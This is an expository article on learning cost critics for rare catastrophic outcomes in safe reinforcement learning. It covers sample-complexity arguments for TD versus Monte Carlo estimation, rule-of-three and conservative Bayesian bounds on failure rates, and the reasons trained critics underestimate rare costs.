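# Learning value estimates for rare catastrophic outcomes from few observed violations

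## What a cost critic estimates

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Some outcomes are so bad that no amount of reward makes up for them, such as a walking robot falling on a bystander or control software wrecking a power grid. Agents that must avoid such outcomes usually rely on a cost critic (many papers call it a safety critic), a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the harm that will follow, often as a probability. The critic learns from observed violations, which are events where the agent breaks a safety constraint. This works well when violations are common, but when they are rare the critic has few examples to learn from. It may have no examples of a catastrophe, a violation so severe that even one occurrence matters.

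### Rewards, costs and a budget

At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. Researchers usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

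These parts make up a Markov decision process. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost c, and a budget d. The agent should find the policy that

maximizes E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over episodes. The cost at a step is often just 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward, instead of setting a budget, cannot check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A budget lets the designer specify the requirement directly. Someone still has to write the cost function, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints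 only move the specification problem from one function to another.

### The cost value function

The cost value function of a policy is the discounted cost that the agent should expect from a given state onward:

V(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | the episode is now in state s]

Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the next action fixed to a. A cost critic approximates V(s) or Q(s, a), nowadays nearly always with a neural network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs the cost critic with a reward critic and defines the cost advantage as Q(s, a) − V(s). If the advantage is positive, the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's usual behavior in that state, and training should make the action less likely. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, that grows while the agent exceeds its cost budget. An error in the critic therefore directly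 affects the policy. If the critic estimates the cost of a dangerous action as zero, a larger weight does not help, because the product is still zero.

What makes V learnable is that its values at neighboring states have to agree. The expected cost from here is the cost of this step plus the discounted expected cost from wherever the agent lands next, s′:

V(s) = E[c + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses it without the discount, which works because the paper's episodes always end.

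There are two basic ways to estimate V from experience. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the costs of complete episodes that started from s. Temporal difference (TD) learning updates V(s) after every step, moving it a small fraction of the way toward c + γV(s′). TD doesn't have to wait for the episode to end, but it relies on V(s′), which is itself an estimate and may be wrong.

### A robot with four states

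For example, a robot starts every episode in the first of four states. In each state, it slips to the next with probability 0.1, and otherwise the episode ends safely. A slip in state 4 is a fall, which has a cost of 1. Everything else has a cost of 0. Without discounting, V(s) is therefore the probability of a fall from state s, and the Bellman equation reduces to multiplying by 0.1 for each step back from the fall.

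| State | Slips that still separate the robot from a fall | True probability of a fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 |

Discounting with γ = 0.99 changes little here, lowering the value of state 1 from 0.0001 to about 0.000097. It matters much more in long episodes, where a fall that is certain to happen 500 steps ahead contributes 0.0066 to the critic's target instead of 1. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) deliberately includes a discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies its constraint to the undiscounted cost of an episode and uses the discounted cost only inside the critic, as a stand-in that is easier to learn. The output of a discounted critic is therefore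 not strictly a probability of failure, even when it lies between 0 and 1 and people read it as one.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "safety" for several different numbers. A critic can be accurate about one of them and useless for another.

**The failure rate of a policy** is the share of its episodes that contain a violation. For the robot it is 0.0001. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, constrain it by requiring the robot to stay in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They stress that this is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost, although a suitably chosen cost constraint can imply it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the inequality that links the two in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability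 of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If a violation ends the episode, as the fall does, the two are equal. If it doesn't, the expected cost can be much higher. A robot that enters a forbidden zone in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps has a failure rate of 0.01 and an expected cost of 0.5. Once the budget exceeds 1, the inequality no longer limits the failure rate, since every probability is at most 1.

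**The failure probability from one state and action** is local. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on it, with I(s) equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

The factor (1 − I(s)) stops the sum at the first failure, so a single episode cannot count twice. The agent then sets the probability of any action whose estimated value exceeds a threshold to zero and samples from the rest. This requires the critic to be accurate in each state where the agent makes a decision, which is harder than measuring the overall failure rate by counting enough episodes. For example, the robot's overall failure rate is 0.0001, even though it falls one time in ten in state 4, where a warning would be most useful.

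The local probability also depends on the policy. Suppose the robot gains a second action, sitting down, which ends the episode safely. The risk of taking one more step from state 3 is then 0.01 if the robot would walk on after slipping into state 4, and 0 if it would sit down. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. A critic that learns from everything the agent did during training, including its reckless early phase, may rate a cautious action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it in the data. They address this by training the critic on the behavior of the policy that the critic itself restricts.

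**The tail of the cost distribution** matters when violations differ in severity. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A robot that scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1, has an expected cost of 1, and so does a robot that has an accident costing 10,000 in one episode out of 10,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst 1% of episodes, it is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second. Some critics learn this tail average instead of the mean, but it adds nothing when each episode's cost can only be 0 or 1. For the four-state robot, the CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes is 0.01, which is the failure rate divided by 0.01.

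**A feasibility function** indicates whether the agent can stay safe from a given state, and it has two versions. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, define the feasible region of a policy as the states from which that policy never reaches a violation. Under this definition, none of the robot's four states is feasible if it always walks on, because it could fall from any of them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) instead counts a state as feasible if at least one policy would keep the constraint at every later step. All four states are feasible under this definition because the robot can sit down.

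Yang and colleagues use the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. In theory, this is zero only where a violation is impossible. But a neural network's output is slightly positive almost everywhere, so they count any state with a value up to 0.1 as feasible. They found that this threshold worked in all of their test environments, and they justify it by assuming that any violation happens within a bounded number of steps. The four-state robot breaks that assumption because most of its episodes never reach a fall. With γ = 0.99, the threshold would count every state as feasible, including state 4, which has a value of 0.099.

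Another feasibility function, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, comes from control theory and makes much better use of near misses. It starts from a function h that measures how far a state is from breaking the constraint, with negative values for safe states and positive values for unsafe ones. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the value of a state is the maximum of h along the future trajectory, and that this value obeys its own Bellman-type equation. A robot that passes ten centimeters from a ledge without falling therefore provides information, whereas a 0-or-1 cost would be the same as if the robot had stayed in the middle of the room. According to *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), however, a continuous h is often unavailable in practice, leaving only the 0-or-1 label.

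### When a rare event matters

Low probability alone does not make an event a problem for learning. Plenty of things happen once in 10,000 episodes and make no difference to anyone's decisions. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built this into their definition. They split the environment into two parts. With probability 1 − ε(s) the next state comes from normal dynamics f, which depend on the agent's action, and with a small probability ε(s) it comes from a separate distribution g, which does not. Their examples are a failed link in a computer network and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. A set of states T counts as a rare events set if three things hold:

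- the normal dynamics never lead into T, whatever the agent does;
- the environment can force a transition into T from at least one state;
- for at least one state, the value function computed as if the rare event never happened differs greatly from the true one.

The last condition depends on the size of the cost as well as the probability. If a fall has a cost of 1, ignoring falls changes the estimated value of state 1 from 0.0001 to 0, which hardly matters. If the cost is a million, the true value is 100, and an estimate of 0 is a serious mistake. The probability is the same in both cases, and so is the relative error (the error divided by the true value), at 100%.

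The condition about the agent's actions is much more restrictive, and most of the violations that cost critics are used for don't meet it. A robot that drives into a hazard, for example, got there through its own actions. Frank and colleagues needed this condition for their method, which makes the event more frequent in a simulator and reweights the results. The four-state robot also departs from their model because no single step is very improbable. The fall is rare because the robot seldom reaches state 4, where falling is fairly likely. Many accidents happen this way, through several ordinary slips in a row.

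### How often violations occur in the standard benchmarks

Most measured results on cost critics come from two related sets of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released the first, Safety Gym. It has 18 environments with constraints, in which one of three robots (a simple point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged walker) moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. The obstacles are circles on the ground, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added robots, tasks and speed limits to the suite.

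Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, and later work kept that number. An agent that meets it exactly commits an unsafe act in 2.5% of its steps. Unconstrained agents exceed this budget. The unconstrained results in *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for this research, include costs from about 46 to 205 per episode on navigation tasks. Across the 26 single-agent tasks that Ji and colleagues report, the unconstrained algorithm PPO incurred costs of 1.3 to 38 times the budget, or roughly 33 to 960 per episode.

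A critic in these tasks gets many positive examples. Ray and colleagues trained their point and car robots for 10 million steps, which would include 250,000 violating steps at 25 violations per episode. If a robot fell once in 10,000 episodes of the same length, the run would contain about one fall.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to budgets that allow any violations. A positive threshold suits what they call soft constraints, such as battery use or wear, but no number of catastrophes is acceptable, so they require the probability of any violation to be zero. Training toward that goal makes violations scarce again. When Yang and colleagues trained agents toward zero violations on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks without their remedy, the share of violating samples in the replay buffer (the store of past transitions from which a critic learns) fell below 1% in nearly all of them.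 The benchmarks are therefore more relevant to rare harms than the budget of 25 suggests. But even when nearly one transition in 100 is a violation, the critic has far more violations to learn from than it would with the robot that falls once in 10,000 episodes, and a method that works on these benchmarks may well fail on that robot.

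## How much data a small probability needs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run n episodes and count the ones with a violation. Dividing the count by n gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the true probability p. Each episode adds a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so the average of n independent episodes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. This number is tiny when p is tiny, which makes the estimate look better than it is. An estimate of 0 for the four-state robot is off by only 0.0001, which ordinary scoring rules barely register. Dividing the variance by p² gives the relative variance:

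(1 − p)/(np)

The typical relative error is the square root of the relative variance, so a relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01. When p = 0.0001, reaching that takes 999,900 episodes, or about 1,000,000.

For small p, the relative variance is close to 1/(np), where np is the expected number of violations. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many violations the data contain. About 100 violations give a relative error of 10%, and 10,000 give 1%. For a simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million episodes.

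### When no violation has occurred

A robot that falls on average once in 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 episodes without a fall. The Monte Carlo estimate is then 0, and putting 0 into the variance formula gives a variance of 0, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no error.

When no violations have been observed, statisticians use the rule of three. The probability of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 2.996/n, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. If p were any higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials.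 *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for the event. The same question applies to robots, because a robot with a broken fall sensor would record no falls even if it fell.

By this rule, showing that the robot falls at most once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a fall. A robot that falls exactly that often would pass the test only one time in 20. Even a robot that is ten times safer would fail it about a quarter of the time.

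### Why one overall rate is not enough

In the four-state example, a critic that must be accurate in every state needs no extra data, because every fall passes through all four states. A million episodes include about 100,000 visits to state 2, 10,000 to state 3 and 1,000 to state 4, and the relative error is close to 10% in each of these states.

In most environments, a violation can happen in many ways. Suppose the robot works in 100 rooms, each with its own four states, and starts equally often in each room. A million episodes still contain about 100 falls, so the estimate of the overall failure rate has a relative error of about 10%. But each room averages only about one fall, and roughly 37 rooms have none. The critic's estimate for any single room has a relative error of about 100%. Reducing that error to 10% in every room would take 100 million episodes. All of these numbers also assume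 a fixed policy, but an agent's policy changes while it is learning.

### Learning from slips that stop short of a fall

The first million episodes contain about 111,000 slips, of which only 100 are falls. Monte Carlo estimation does not use the other slips, because for state 1 it records only whether the episode ended in a fall. Temporal difference learning can use them. The probability of a fall from state 1 is the product of four slip probabilities, and the critic can learn each one from any visit to the corresponding state.

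Suppose the data contain m visits to each state. Each estimated slip probability has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1m) = 9/m. The relative variances of independent factors approximately add when they are small, so the product has a relative variance of about 36/m. Reducing this to 0.01 requires 3,600 visits per state, or 14,400 transitions, compared with about 1.1 million transitions in the million Monte Carlo episodes.

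Those visits require placing the robot in state 4 3,600 times, and it will fall in about 360 of them, which is more falls than Monte Carlo needed. Dividing the visits differently among the states helps only a little, because the last step alone contributes 9 divided by the number of visits to state 4. A 10% error therefore takes at least 900 visits and 90 falls, however much data the other states have. TD has reduced the number of episodes here but not the number of catastrophes, which is a good trade in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot. The number of falls drops only if a fall is nearly certain from the last state. With a final slip probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, that step would need only about 10 falls.

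The result is very different if every episode starts in state 1. With N episodes, the TD estimate multiplies four fractions:

(visits to 2 / N) × (visits to 3 / visits to 2) × (visits to 4 / visits to 3) × (falls / visits to 4)

Everything cancels except falls/N, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. Both methods therefore have the same relative variance, 9,999/N. The four steps contribute 9/N, 90/N, 900/N and 9,000/N, so nine tenths of the variance comes from state 4, which the robot reaches once in 1,000 episodes. TD can't compensate for having so few visits to that state.

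### Cheng and Weare's theorem

The gain from good coverage is not special to four states. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, proved a general version for least-squares TD, a method that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then solves the Bellman equations for all states at once. For a large number of samples M, and using single transitions, they show that M times the relative variance is at most the following sum over pairs of different states k and ℓ:

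Σ S(k, ℓ) / (μ(k) · Q(k, ℓ)²)

Here S(k, ℓ) is the probability of moving from k to ℓ in one step, and μ(k) is the share of samples that start in k. Q(k, ℓ) measures how well the two states are connected, as the probability that the process, starting in k, reaches ℓ before it returns to k or ends.

Connectivity limits how much the risk can differ between two states. If the process gets from k to ℓ with probability Q, the risk at k is at least Q times the risk at ℓ. Then a small mistake about how often k leads to ℓ can't change the estimate for k by an enormous factor. When Q is close to zero, ℓ may be vastly more dangerous than k, and the same mistake can dominate the estimate.

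To turn the sum into a growth rate, Cheng and Weare consider environments with a finite number of states, n, and make three assumptions:

- Every state from which the process can continue receives at least a share α/n of the starting points, for some constant α that does not depend on n.
- Steps with a probability of at least c connect every such state to every other state, and c stays the same as n grows.
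- The probability of a jump falls off quickly with distance, at least as fast as exp(−βd²), where d is the number of likely steps between the two states.

Two states that are d likely steps apart have a connection probability Q of at least cᵈ. The squared term in the denominator therefore shrinks at most exponentially with d. The jump probability in the numerator shrinks faster because its exponent contains d², which keeps the ratio below a fixed limit for every pair. There are about n² pairs, and the starting shares contribute another factor of n, so the relative variance grows no faster than n³. Under the same assumptions, the relative variance of Monte Carlo can grow exponentially.

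The bound is tighter when each state leads only to its neighbors. The sum then has about 2n nonzero terms instead of n², and since Q is never smaller than S, each term is at most n/(αc). So the relative variance grows no faster than n², but the bound is also inversely proportional to c, the probability of the least likely step that the chain depends on. The four-state robot strictly breaks the second assumption, because it never goes back from state 4 to state 1, but the direct calculation gives the same kind of growth. If the robot had to slip eight times instead of four, a 10% error would require 57,600 evenly spread transitions, compared with 10 billion episodes for Monte Carlo.

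Cheng and Weare tested the theory on a line of n states, where the process moves only between neighbors and tends to linger at the two ends and in the middle. They used 20, 40 and 80 states, chose starting points uniformly, and repeated each experiment 30,000 times with 10n³ sampled transitions. In one experiment they estimated the average time until the process reaches either end, which grows exponentially with n, and in the other the probability of reaching the far end before the near one. In both, the relative error variance grew more slowly than n³ for TD but exponentially for Monte Carlo.

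The second experiment is closer to what a cost critic does. With 80 states, the exact formula gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that a process starting one step from the near end reaches the far end. The sample was 5.12 million single transitions. Even if each had been a complete episode from that state, only one or two would have reached the far end on average.

They then drew the starting points from the states where the process naturally spends its time, instead of spreading them evenly. This is roughly what one gets by cutting a long recording into short pieces. With this data, the relative variance of TD also grew exponentially. With 80 states, TD usually produced no estimate, because the equations had no solution given the data. An agent's ordinary experience is much more like this second kind of data, since a competent agent spends little time close to disaster.

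The error also depends on the length of the recorded pieces. In a slower version of the chain with 40 states, it was smallest with pieces of about 30 steps. Single steps carried too little information because the process usually stayed in the same state, and very long pieces reduced the method to Monte Carlo. Cheng and Weare also warn that the standard online form of TD, which makes one small update at a time, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. Their result concerns how much information the data contain, and an incremental learner may take a long time to extract it.

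### Paths that merge

Dangerous states can be visited more often by deliberately starting in them, or by having many paths that lead through the same states. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain the second way with an online shop that tests 100 versions of a webpage. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates each page's sales rate from that page's visitors alone. TD multiplies each page's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors of all 100 pages.

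They also give the exact size of the gain. As the number of episodes grows, the mean squared error of TD divided by that of Monte Carlo approaches what they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a state s, this coefficient is a weighted average, over later states s′, of the share of visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. Later states get more weight if they are likely to follow s and add more variance. When every episode starts in the robot's state 1, all visits to later states come after a visit to state 1, so the coefficient is 1 and TD has no advantage over Monte Carlo.

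Learning the values of the 100 rooms takes less data if the rooms share a staircase. Each room then has its own state 1, but a slip in any room takes the robot to the same states 2, 3 and 4. The coefficient for each room is about 0.011. TD reaches a 10% error for every room after roughly 1.1 million ordinary episodes, all starting in the rooms, whereas Monte Carlo needs 100 million. About 110 falls are enough for all 100 rooms, because each fall improves the critic's estimate for every room. Slips can replace catastrophes in the sense that they connect many situations to a few shared ones, and only the values of the shared ones have to be learned from catastrophes.

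In simulations with random chains five states wide and 120 steps long, Cheikhi and Russo found that TD's error in estimating the value of a single state was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. For the difference in value between two states, TD's error was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. An agent uses these differences to choose between actions. TD estimates them well because two paths that meet share the same estimate from that point on, so much of the error cancels.

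Whether paths merge also depends on how the critic represents a state. If the robot's state includes the room it came from, the critic treats the staircase as 100 separate staircases, and TD loses its advantage. Leaving the room out is safe only if it no longer affects the risk once the robot reaches the stairs. If one room has a wet floor and the robot arrives with slippery feet, the shared risk estimate is too low for that room and too high for the others, and more data would not correct it. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a system should learn the right compromise between merging paths and keeping them separate.

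### What changes with neural networks

Both theorems assume a table with one entry per state. A walking robot with continuous joint positions never returns to exactly the same state, so experience from different runs merges only if the network treats similar states alike. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied this on a grid where an agent carries boxes to target positions. They trained agents on parts of a task and tested them on combinations that had not occurred in training. Agents that learned from complete returns, like those that used TD, could often combine their experience. TD did slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference. When agents had to move several boxes across the grid by combining familiar moves in an unfamiliar way, performance dropped quickly as the number of boxes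 grew, and even TD could fail.

These experiments measured success at reaching goals, not accuracy in estimating a probability of 0.0001. But they suggest that the 77-fold difference between 1.1 million and 14,400 transitions doesn't carry over to a neural critic. A network may get some of the benefit of merging without TD, and TD may not provide that benefit when the network fails to recognize that two situations are alike.

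Networks can also give similar values to states that should have very different ones. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, trained critics on a simulated agent that wandered at random through a space divided by walls. One map had two rooms with no passage between them and a reward in only one, so the true value in the other room was zero. A Monte Carlo critic made errors close to the wall, where the true value changes too abruptly for a smooth network to fit. The TD critic made similar errors and then spread them across the room, because each state's target includes the estimate for the next one. The estimates on the side with the reward also seemed too low.

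They call this leakage propagation and work it out for a simple line of states. If the network is forced into an error α at one end, the error s states away is αrˢ, where r approaches 1 as the discount factor γ does. If the process moves toward the error with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4, then 5% of the error remains ten states away with γ = 0.9, and 64% with γ = 0.99. Safety critics usually need the higher γ for distant accidents to affect their estimates at all. An error that would hardly matter when estimating a reward can ruin an estimate of a small probability, since an error of 0.01 is 100 times the true risk in the robot's state 1.

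The idea has worked with neural networks. *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data* (2022) describes a method that predicted sudden warmings of the stratosphere in a 75-dimensional model, using simulated trajectories much shorter than the time between warmings. In a smaller model with an accurate reference solution, having data from the improbable region between the stable states and giving these data enough weight were important. The method also needs two independent trajectories from each starting point, which a simulator can supply but a log of real operation usually can't.

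### Catastrophes without warning

All of this works only if the catastrophe happens in stages. Three robots can have the same failure rate of 0.0001 and require very different amounts of data:

| How the fall happens | Transitions for a 10% error with TD, spread evenly over the states |
| --- | --- |
| Four slips, each with probability 0.1 | 14,400 |
| Two slips, each with probability 0.01 | 39,600 |
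| One step with probability 0.0001 | 999,900 |

In the last row there is no intermediate state to learn from, so TD is the same as Monte Carlo. The gust of wind in Frank and colleagues' definition of rare events is an example. A catastrophe can also have stages that the critic's inputs don't show, such as a crack growing inside a joint. If the crack causes a fall, the state before the fall looks ordinary in those inputs, so the fall belongs in the last row even though the crack grew gradually.

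### Systems that have not failed yet

There may be no examples of the worst catastrophes. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't use what the designers know about the system. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. With no failures in the data, however, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may favor low failure rates more than anyone intended.

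Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for a few facts about the prior and then uses the worst prior that fits them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is below some less strict bound b. If there are no failures, the worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The safe possibility is then as unsafe as the assessor's belief allows, and the unsafe one is so close to acceptable that a clean record hardly counts against it. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below b is at least

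θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Solving for the number of miles that gives a confidence C yields approximately

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (b − ε)

The example uses the 2013 human fatality rate in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as b, and one hundredth of it as ε. The classical calculation, the rule of three, requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car met the goal ε, and 476 million if the assessor was 10% confident. At 50% confidence (θ = 0.5), it requires 273 million, nearly the same as the rule of three. An assessor who needs less testing than the rule of three requires therefore already believes that the system is more likely than not to meet a much stricter standard.

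For the robot, with b = 0.0001 and ε = 0.000001, the same two priors require about 7,500 and 52,000 episodes without a fall, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. No amount of testing can establish a bound below ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't distinguish a system that just meets the goal from a better one.

A single failure greatly increases the mileage needed. To show a rate of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles with the 90% prior, the formula requires about 186 million miles without a fatality. With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues put the figure at 3.88 billion miles.

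Their results for software updates are even more relevant to a learning agent, because every policy update creates a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that version B is at least as safe, B still needs to drive about 19 million miles itself. If the assessor is only 80% confident, B needs 170 million miles, which is more than A needed from the start, because the assessor's belief about the engineering goal applied only to A.

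The worst-case prior can require a lot of data even when the assessor's facts look harmless. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared it with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, for software that responds to individual demands, such as a reactor's protection system. For three different reliability targets, the uniform prior required 4,602 demands without a failure, while the conservative method required about 39,000 to 52,000. The facts used in the conservative method were all true of the uniform prior, so the difference comes entirely from what the assessor left unspecified.

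These calculations also assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that are not independent. With a reinforcement learning agent, it is an easy mistake to count each time step as an independent test, when a thousand safe steps in one corridor are much weaker evidence than a thousand safe episodes in different places.

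A cost critic would need this kind of estimate for each dangerous state, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, made one for an underwater robot that turns valves. They point out that engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete, so the only usable data are free of catastrophes. They therefore split the problem. Ordinary transitions, such as entering muddy water and getting out again, occur often enough to estimate from counts. For the step from an unsafe state to a catastrophe, they assume only a confidence θ that the catastrophe is impossible from there. After n transitions out of that state without a catastrophe, the expected probability of one is at most

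[(1 − θ)/θ] · [1/(n + 1)] · [1 − 1/(n + 1)]ⁿ

which is close to 0.37(1 − θ)/(θn) for large n. In a simulation of 49 missions with θ = 0.9, the estimate was 0.000032, about three times the true value of 0.00001. The prior enters as a plain multiplier. After 1,000 safe transitions the bound is about 0.00004 for an assessor who began with 90% confidence and 0.00037 for one who began with 50%, and the second assessor would need about 9,000 safe transitions to get down to the first one's number.

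## Why learned critics put rare costs too low

A Monte Carlo estimate from a few episodes may be far off, but its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, so a shortage of violations doesn't by itself make a critic too optimistic. Trained cost critics, however, are often biased. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured the critic's errors in SAC-Lag, a standard algorithm that combines a Lagrange multiplier with learning from a replay buffer. They repeatedly paused training, ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within its budget.

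Several mechanisms make the estimates too low. Imbalanced data affect every critic, including one trained only on data from a fixed policy. Further errors arise when the agent uses the critic to choose its actions, and more arise when its behavior improves so much that violations disappear from the data.

### Training data that are nearly all zeros

Suppose a critic for the four-state robot learns from transitions labeled 1 if the episode ended in a fall and 0 if it didn't. A network that outputs 0 in every state has an average squared error of 0.00036. A critic that outputs the exact risk in every state still has an error of 0.00035, because knowing the risk doesn't reveal which episodes will end in a fall. Learning the exact risk therefore lowers the loss by only 0.00001, or about 3%.

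The loss still has its minimum at the true probabilities, so a large enough network with unlimited data would learn them, but slowly. If one transition in 10,000 is a violation, about 97% of training batches with 256 transitions contain none, and each of those batches pulls the estimates toward zero. The estimates are also skewed. After 1,000 episodes, a Monte Carlo estimate for state 1 is exactly 0 in 90% of cases and at least ten times too high in the other 10%. The average is correct, but a single trained critic's estimate will most likely be too low.

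Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gives a much clearer signal than squared error when a risk estimate is too low. For a state with a true risk of 0.0001, an estimate of 0.00001 raises the average squared error by 0.008% and the average cross-entropy by about 14%. However, the cross-entropy signal still comes only from the few examples that contain a violation.

Networks tend to blur similar states together, which distorts the estimates for dangerous states most because those states are the least common. If a network gives states 3 and 4 the same output, the best output is the average of their risks, weighted by how often each state occurs. The robot visits state 3 ten times as often as state 4, so this average is 0.018. That is less than twice the true risk of 0.01 in state 3, but less than a fifth of the true risk of 0.1 in state 4. If the network gives all four states the same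 output, the estimate for state 4 falls to 0.00036.

### The minimum of noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how errors that average zero can become a systematic bias. They studied Q-learning, a form of TD learning in which the target for an action includes the highest estimated value among the next actions. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the highest tends to be too high. A safe agent looks for the lowest estimated cost instead, and that estimate tends to be too low.

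Let Q(a) be the true cost of an action and Q̂(a) an estimate whose error averages zero. Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for a*, so taking averages gives

E[min Q̂(a)] ≤ E[Q̂(a*)] = Q(a*) = min Q(a)

The two sides are equal only if a* always has the lowest estimate. Whenever noise pushes another action's estimate below that of a*, the minimum falls with it. No opposite error offsets this, because the minimum can never be higher than the estimate for a*.

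For example, suppose that two actions each have a true cost of 0.01, and that their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. Here the expected average is 0.01 and the expected distance is 2 × 0.01/√π, or about 0.0113. The expected minimum is therefore 0.01 − 0.0056 = 0.0044, less than half the true cost, even though neither estimate is biased. With ten such actions, the expected minimum would be −0.0054, although costs cannot be negative.

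Thrun and Schwartz calculated the bias for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, it is

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is a third of ε for two actions and two thirds for five. The bias is largest when all actions have the same true value, and it vanishes when the best action is so much better that the errors can't change the order. They expected it to be small in games, where only a few moves are good, and large in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places. Rare costs resemble the navigation case because in most states nearly every action has a risk close to zero, so the differences between actions are much smaller than the network's errors.

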